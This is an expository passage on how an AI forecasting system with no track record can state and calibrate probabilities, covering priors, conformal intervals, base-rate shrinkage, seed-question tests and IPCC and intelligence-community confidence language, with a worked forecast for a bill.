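Laplace's rule of succession comes from a prior in which every success rate is equally likely. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0% and 100%, which gives an estimate of (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1) after *s* successes in *n* trials. Both give 50% before any trials, but after one success in one trial, Laplace's estimate is 67% and Jeffreys's is 75%.

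Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for assessing safety-critical software that doesn't require a complete prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) have the assessor state only how likely the failure rate is to lie in certain ranges. Many priors fit such a partial belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest chance of future success.

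For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the failure rate is 5% or less and have no further opinion. Before any trials, the worst case assigns 90% probability to a failure rate of exactly 5% and 10% to certain failure, so the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Twenty successes rule out certain failure. The worst case for the next event then assigns that prior 10% to a failure rate of about 10%, which is high enough to lower the forecast but low enough to be compatible with 20 successes.

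Imprecise probability methods use a set of priors and report the range of resulting estimates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with a coin that has landed heads three times in ten tosses. If the set contains every Beta prior worth two tosses, whatever its mean, the estimated chance of heads ranges from 25% (3/12) to 42% (5/12).

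The table applies all four methods to the record of 20 successes:

| Method | Next event, before any trials | Next event, after 20 successes | Next 20 events all succeed, after 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 95.5% | 51% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 97.6% | 71% |
| Conservative, with the belief above | 85.5% | 94.8% | 35% |
| Imprecise, priors worth two trials | 0–100% | 91–100% | 26–100% |

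After 20 successes, the methods give roughly similar probabilities for the next event but still widely different ones for a long run of events. Before any trials, each method's estimate comes entirely from its assumptions. The conservative method's 85.5% looks more informative than Laplace's 50% only because the assessor supplied a strong belief.

The differences are larger when the claim is more demanding. Salako and Muhammad consider software that must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. With Laplace's uniform prior, it first has to handle 4,602 tasks without failure, compared with about 39,000 to 47,000 with conservative priors that agree with the uniform one only on the probabilities of three ranges. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, finds that after 43 deaths a conservative analysis would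 require 10 to 20 times as many miles as one with a uniform or Jeffreys prior.

This kind of caution is hard to carry over to forecasting. In the example of the 90% belief, a single failure would reduce the worst-case chance of success to zero, however many successes came with it, because the worst case puts the 90% on software that never fails, which the failure rules out, and the rest on software that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad defend such results as showing what weak evidence can't exclude. That defense makes sense for a nuclear plant's protection system, but they also point out that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. A low chance of success is the cautious answer for software, but a low chance of the bill passing is not cautious for a company that the bill would put out of business.

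When there are no trials, a forecaster can honestly give a range of 0% to 100%, but nobody can act on that range or calculate its Brier score. A range is more useful next to a single probability, where it shows how much that probability depends on assumptions.

### Why a 95% interval needs 19 past cases

If a user asks for a number, such as how many votes a bill will get, conformal prediction can build an interval from past errors without a prior. It assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely.

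Suppose a system has 19 past errors on comparable questions. If all 20 errors are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. An interval that extends by the largest past error on either side of the new forecast will therefore contain the actual value at least 95% of the time. With 18 past errors, the guarantee is 18/19, or 94.7%, and the only interval sure to reach 95% is one that includes every possible value. An 80% interval needs four past cases, a 90% interval needs nine, and a 99% interval needs 99.

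Nineteen past errors is a bare minimum. With only nineteen, the interval's width depends entirely on the largest error, so one outlier could make the interval too wide to use.

Stronger assumptions allow intervals from fewer cases. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) uses numbers from a 1900 experiment in which students drew balls from an urn. The first 19 numbers ranged from 10 to 22. If we assume only exchangeability, that range is a 90% interval for the next number, since the chance of a new highest or lowest value is at most 2 in 20. A formula that also assumes a normal distribution gives a 95% interval of 10 to 23. The next number was 16. The same formula can give a 95% interval after only two numbers, 17 and 20, but that interval runs from about −15 to 52.

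For yes-or-no questions the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The method returns a set of answers, which can contain "yes", "no", both or neither (in which case it is certain to be wrong). A set with both answers is certain to be right, so a system could be right 95% of the time by often returning both. Shafer and Vovk stress that the 95% is a property of the procedure and may not be a fair betting probability once the set is known.

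Exchangeability is also doubtful for events that unfold over time. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a weaker assumption, because whether a country is at war this month depends on whether it was at war last month. The paper identifies a special problem with countries whose history contains only one state, such as unbroken peace. A country that has never gone to war has no examples of how its wars begin. The same difficulty arises with a parliament that has never voted on a similar bill.

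### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors both give 50% when there are no data, because they are symmetric between success and failure. That symmetry is rarely sensible for a real question, so 50% is usually a poor default for a system with no record. For example, most bills fail, so a forecast that a bill will pass should usually start below 50%.

The Brier score shows what to report instead. A forecaster who states *p* but is unsure of the true chance *q* can average the expected penalty given earlier, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), over the possible values of *q*. Writing *m* for the mean of those values, the result is

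(*p* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*),

which is smallest when *p* = *m*. The best report is the expected chance, and the spread of possible chances around it makes no difference. The same holds for every proper score.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill's chance of passing is equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 30%. The average is 14%, and reporting it has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.12. Reporting 50% always has a penalty of 0.25. The forecaster should report how unsure they are about the bill's chance in a separate statement about confidence.

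Treating 50% as neutral leads to contradictions. If ten companies bid for one contract, a system that knows nothing about them can't give each a 50% chance of winning, because the chances would add up to 500%. It should start from 10% each.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "about as likely as not" as a probability of 33% to 66% and tells its authors not to use the phrase to express a lack of knowledge (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*).

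### Moving a forecast towards the base rate

Suppose 10% of bills pending at the same point in earlier years passed within seven months, and the system's unadjusted forecast is 80%. If nobody knows how well the system forecasts legislation, a forecast between 10% and 80% makes sense, and there are two simple ways to choose one.

One way to combine a forecast of 80% with a base rate of 10% is to take the midpoint of their log-odds. The odds are 4 to 1 for the forecast and 1 to 9 for the base rate, and their geometric mean is √(4 × 1/9) = 2/3, which is a probability of 40%. Another way is to average the two probabilities, which gives (0.8 + 0.1)/2, or 45%.

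Each rule reflects a different belief about what might be wrong with the forecast. A system that moves from odds of 1:9 to 4:1 has treated its evidence as 36 times as likely if the bill passes as if it fails. Going halfway in log-odds replaces the 36 with its square root, 6, which suits a system that reads evidence in the right direction but exaggerates its strength. The even mixture suits a system whose forecast has a 50% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being worthless, with the base rate applying if it is worthless.

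The choice of rule makes little difference at 40% and 45%, but it matters for extreme forecasts. If the system had given 99%, the halfway point in log-odds would be 77%, while the even mixture would be about 55%. The mixture could never exceed 55%, however strong the evidence.

Both rules can count the base rate twice. Some systems, such as the merger forecaster, already start from a base rate and adjust it. If the system reached 80% that way, pulling it back to 10% discounts the evidence a second time. Before shrinking a forecast, a developer should therefore find out how the system reached it, for instance by asking for the starting point and each adjustment separately.

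### How the reference class and the weight drive the answer

Suppose 10% of all pending bills pass, but only 2% of those the government opposes and 30% of those with sponsors from several parties. A bill with both features belongs to all three classes, and too few past bills had both to give a rate for the combination.

The table uses the log-odds rule with different base rates and different weights on the system's 80%:

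| Weight on the system's forecast | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | 21% | 43% |
| 50% | 22% | 40% | 57% |
| 75% | 52% | 62% | 70% |

The answers range from 7% to 70% even though the evidence about the bill is the same. A developer who picks the class and the weight after seeing the results could get almost any forecast, so it is best to fix both in advance for each type of question. The class should also match the question's time horizon, because the share of bills that pass in a four-year parliament would be far too high a base rate for the next seven months.

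A narrower class of past cases is usually more relevant, but it has fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. If only 20 past bills had sponsors from several parties and six passed, the exact 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 12% to 54%. The developer also shouldn't count the feature that defines the class twice. If the system raised its forecast to 80% partly because of the sponsors, the developer shouldn't also start from the 30% rate for bills with such sponsors.

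The weight given to a model's own forecast is harder to justify than the choice of reference class. Corrections fitted to other subjects can suggest a starting value, though they may not transfer. The weight should be low at first, because the model that rated its chances of solving open conjectures at 62% on average solved only 10%. After a few outcomes on the new subject, the weight should begin to change.

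One can calculate how much trust in the system would justify reporting its forecast unchanged. Suppose the bill's true chance is either 80%, the system's forecast, or 10%, the base rate. Reporting 40% instead of 80% raises the expected Brier score by 0.16 if the system is right and lowers it by 0.40 if the base rate is right. Reporting 80% is therefore better only if the chance that the system is right is above 0.40/0.56, or about 71%.

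### A ceiling for near-certain forecasts

A system may be nearly certain of the facts and still answer the wrong question. It might misread a deadline, miss a condition in the small print or confuse two bills with similar names. In the earlier backtest, one model took "MATS" for a trucking show instead of an academic program. If the chance of having misread the question is *e*, and the event's chance in that case is *b*, a forecast of *p* should become

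(1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *b*.

With *e* = 5%, *b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the formula gives 0.9405 + 0.025, or about 0.966. Even if the system were completely certain of its reading of the evidence (*p* = 1), the result would be only 0.975. A second check of the wording can raise this limit by lowering *e*, but more research into the facts can't.

The fallback of 0.5 is also an assumption, and a base rate is often better. With a fallback of 10%, a forecast of 0.99 becomes about 0.946. Some misreadings reverse the answer. On KalshiBench, for example, models apparently gave their confidence in "no" when the prompt asked for the probability of "yes". The fallback is then 0.01, and the forecast becomes 0.941.

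Estimating *e* also requires a record, but the record can come from any subject. The developer can check how often the system misread past questions without waiting for any events. By the same calculation as before, 59 questions in a row without a misreading support an error rate below 5%, and 299 support one below 1%.

A fixed ceiling comes with a matching floor, which can make forecasts of rare events too high. With a 5% error rate and a fallback of 0.5, no forecast can go below 2.5%. In the earlier example of 200 one-week questions about rare events, each with a true chance of 0.4%, a system held at the floor would predict five events when fewer than one is expected. If the fallback were the base rate of 0.4%, the floor would drop to 0.02% and the forecasts could stay where they were. Ceilings are therefore most useful when an extreme forecast goes against the base rate.

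### What excessive caution costs

Shrinkage and ceilings protect against overconfidence, but they can also make forecasts less accurate. If the bill's true chance is 80% and the system reports 40%, its expected Brier score is 0.32, worse than the 0.25 it would get by reporting 50%.

How much a wrong forecast costs a user depends on the decision. Suppose a company would lose $1 million if the bill passed and can insure against this for $550,000. Given a forecast of 40%, it would not buy the insurance. If the true chance is 80%, that choice costs it an average of $250,000 more than insuring would. The opposite error is worse here, since a company that trusts a forecast of 80% when the true chance is 10% wastes an average of $450,000. If insurance were cheaper, the forecast that was too low could be the worse error. The system usually doesn't know what the user will do with the number, so it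 should report the probability it believes and leave the safety margin to the user.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, bars analysts from avoiding difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong (*Analytic Standards*, Directive 203, 2015).

### Seed questions as a quick test

A system with no record on a subject can build a small one quickly. Roger Cooke developed a method for human experts in which they answer "seed" questions from their own field before the questions of real interest. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, so about 90% of the true values should fall between the 5th and the 95th.

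Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate the test with ten questions. A well-calibrated expert should expect one true value to fall outside the 90% intervals. By chance, three or more would fall outside 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The full score is a p-value that also depends on how the true values are divided between the two halves of each interval. When analysts combine the experts' answers, they weight each expert by this score together with a measure of how narrow the expert's intervals are.

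Most experts are poorly calibrated. In 33 studies with about 320 experts, only 87 scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that someone is well calibrated. About a third scored below 0.0001. In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species had done to the Great Lakes, and their scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. An equal-weight combination of all nine scored 0.044, while a combination using Cooke's weights, which included only two of them, scored 0.928. That comparison favors Cooke's weights because the same 13 questions were used to set the weights and to score them. But when analysts later scored Cooke's weights on seed questions held out from the fitting, those weights still did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

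The choice of seed questions matters. According to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and their answers to those don't predict how well they do in their own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions about future values in the same subject, in exactly the same format as the questions of interest. For an AI system, future values also can't leak. Before forecasting the bill, the system could forecast how many bills the parliament will pass in January and the margins in several scheduled votes.

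The usual recommendation was eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15. That is still far fewer than the 86 forecasts needed to tell 90% from 80%, partly because Cooke's method is good only at finding large errors. Suppose an evaluator flags a system when four or more of 15 true values fall outside its 90% intervals. The evaluator would flag a calibrated system 6% of the time. A system whose intervals contain only 60% of the true values would be flagged 91% of the time, but one whose intervals contain 80% would be flagged only 35% of the time.

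Numerical questions test calibration efficiently because every interval tests the same 90% claim. Probabilities for yes-or-no events usually vary from question to question, and Hanea and Nane note that scoring them reliably takes many more seed questions. A good result on numerical intervals is only indirect evidence that event probabilities are well calibrated, because skill at one format may not carry over to another.

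Seed questions that share a cause can also produce a misleading calibration score. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because of one shared anomaly. If the parliament dissolved unexpectedly in January, most of the system's seed forecasts about it would be wrong for the same reason.

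Researchers have begun to use seed questions with language models. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted the answers of seven models by their logarithmic scores on a fifth of the questions in each subject. On the remaining questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the weighted answers were 87.8% accurate, compared with 83.8% for a plain average of the models. The best single model scored 88.0%, so weighting helped mainly by limiting the influence of weaker models. The plain average made confident errors about as rarely as the weighted one (1.8% of answers for both), but its Brier score was worse, at 0.277 against 0.231, and much of its caution was unnecessary. These were exam questions with fixed answers, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts.

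*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses substitute tasks to check language models' estimates of risks that nobody can measure directly. In one check, models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the other agents' results. The two strongest models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 or higher. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the models had closely comparable results to work from, which a forecaster lacks on an unfamiliar question.

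### Separating likelihood from confidence

If the seed test is too small to show how good a forecast is, the system has to tell the user so. The IPCC and US intelligence agencies have rules for this, and both distinguish the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment.

IPCC authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret these levels as probabilities. Authors express probabilities with separate likelihood terms, such as "very likely" for 90–100%. Under the guidance, an author who gives a probability for an event should have high or very high confidence in it. When the evidence is weaker, the author may have to describe it without giving a number.

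A system that applied that rule strictly would give no forecast for the bill. This may be reasonable in a scientific assessment, but a company deciding whether to buy insurance would then have to guess the probability itself, probably with less information than the system had.

Directive 203 fits forecasting better. It requires analysts to give the likelihood of an event on a fixed scale, where "likely" means 55–80%, and to explain the basis for their uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge and how current their information is. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would change the judgment. To avoid confusion, the directive bars them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

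The rule has not ended the confusion. In a 2019 critique that ODNI released in 2024, the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) argues that the same factors determine both measures and that agencies define confidence levels differently. Most reports seem to default to "moderate" confidence. NIU also considers it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. This objection is right when the extreme probability rests on weak evidence about the particular case, since the forecaster should then have moved it towards the base rate. But an extreme probability can also come straight from a base rate. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about two peaceful neighbours can still be nearly certain that neither will invade the other tomorrow.

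A label such as "low confidence" is less useful than the reasons for it and an estimate of how far new evidence would move the forecast. That estimate has to be consistent with the current forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the parliament will schedule a final vote on a bill by the end of March. If the forecast for the bill would rise to 70% if the vote is scheduled by then and fall to 10% if it isn't, today's forecast must be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%.

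### A forecast written out in full

The forecast below for the bill uses the log-odds rule with equal weights. It omits the adjustment for misreading the question, because a 5% chance of a misreading, with a fallback of 50%, would move the forecast only from 40% to 40.5%. A later reader can use the date of the evidence to apply the discount for ageing facts.

> There is a 40% chance that the parliament will pass the bill by 30 June 2027. The bill counts as passed once it wins its final vote, even if it is not yet in force. Of the bills pending at the same point in the past ten years, 10% passed within seven months. The system's unadjusted forecast was 80%, and the final figure gives the two equal weight in log-odds. Base rates for narrower groups of bills range from 2% to 30% and would give forecasts from 22% to 57%. Confidence in this forecast is low because the system has no scored forecasts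 about legislation and the equal weighting is a judgment that no data support. The most recent important evidence is a statement by the bill's sponsors on 24 November 2026. The forecast will rise to about 70% if the parliament schedules a final vote by 31 March, and fall to about 10% if it does not.
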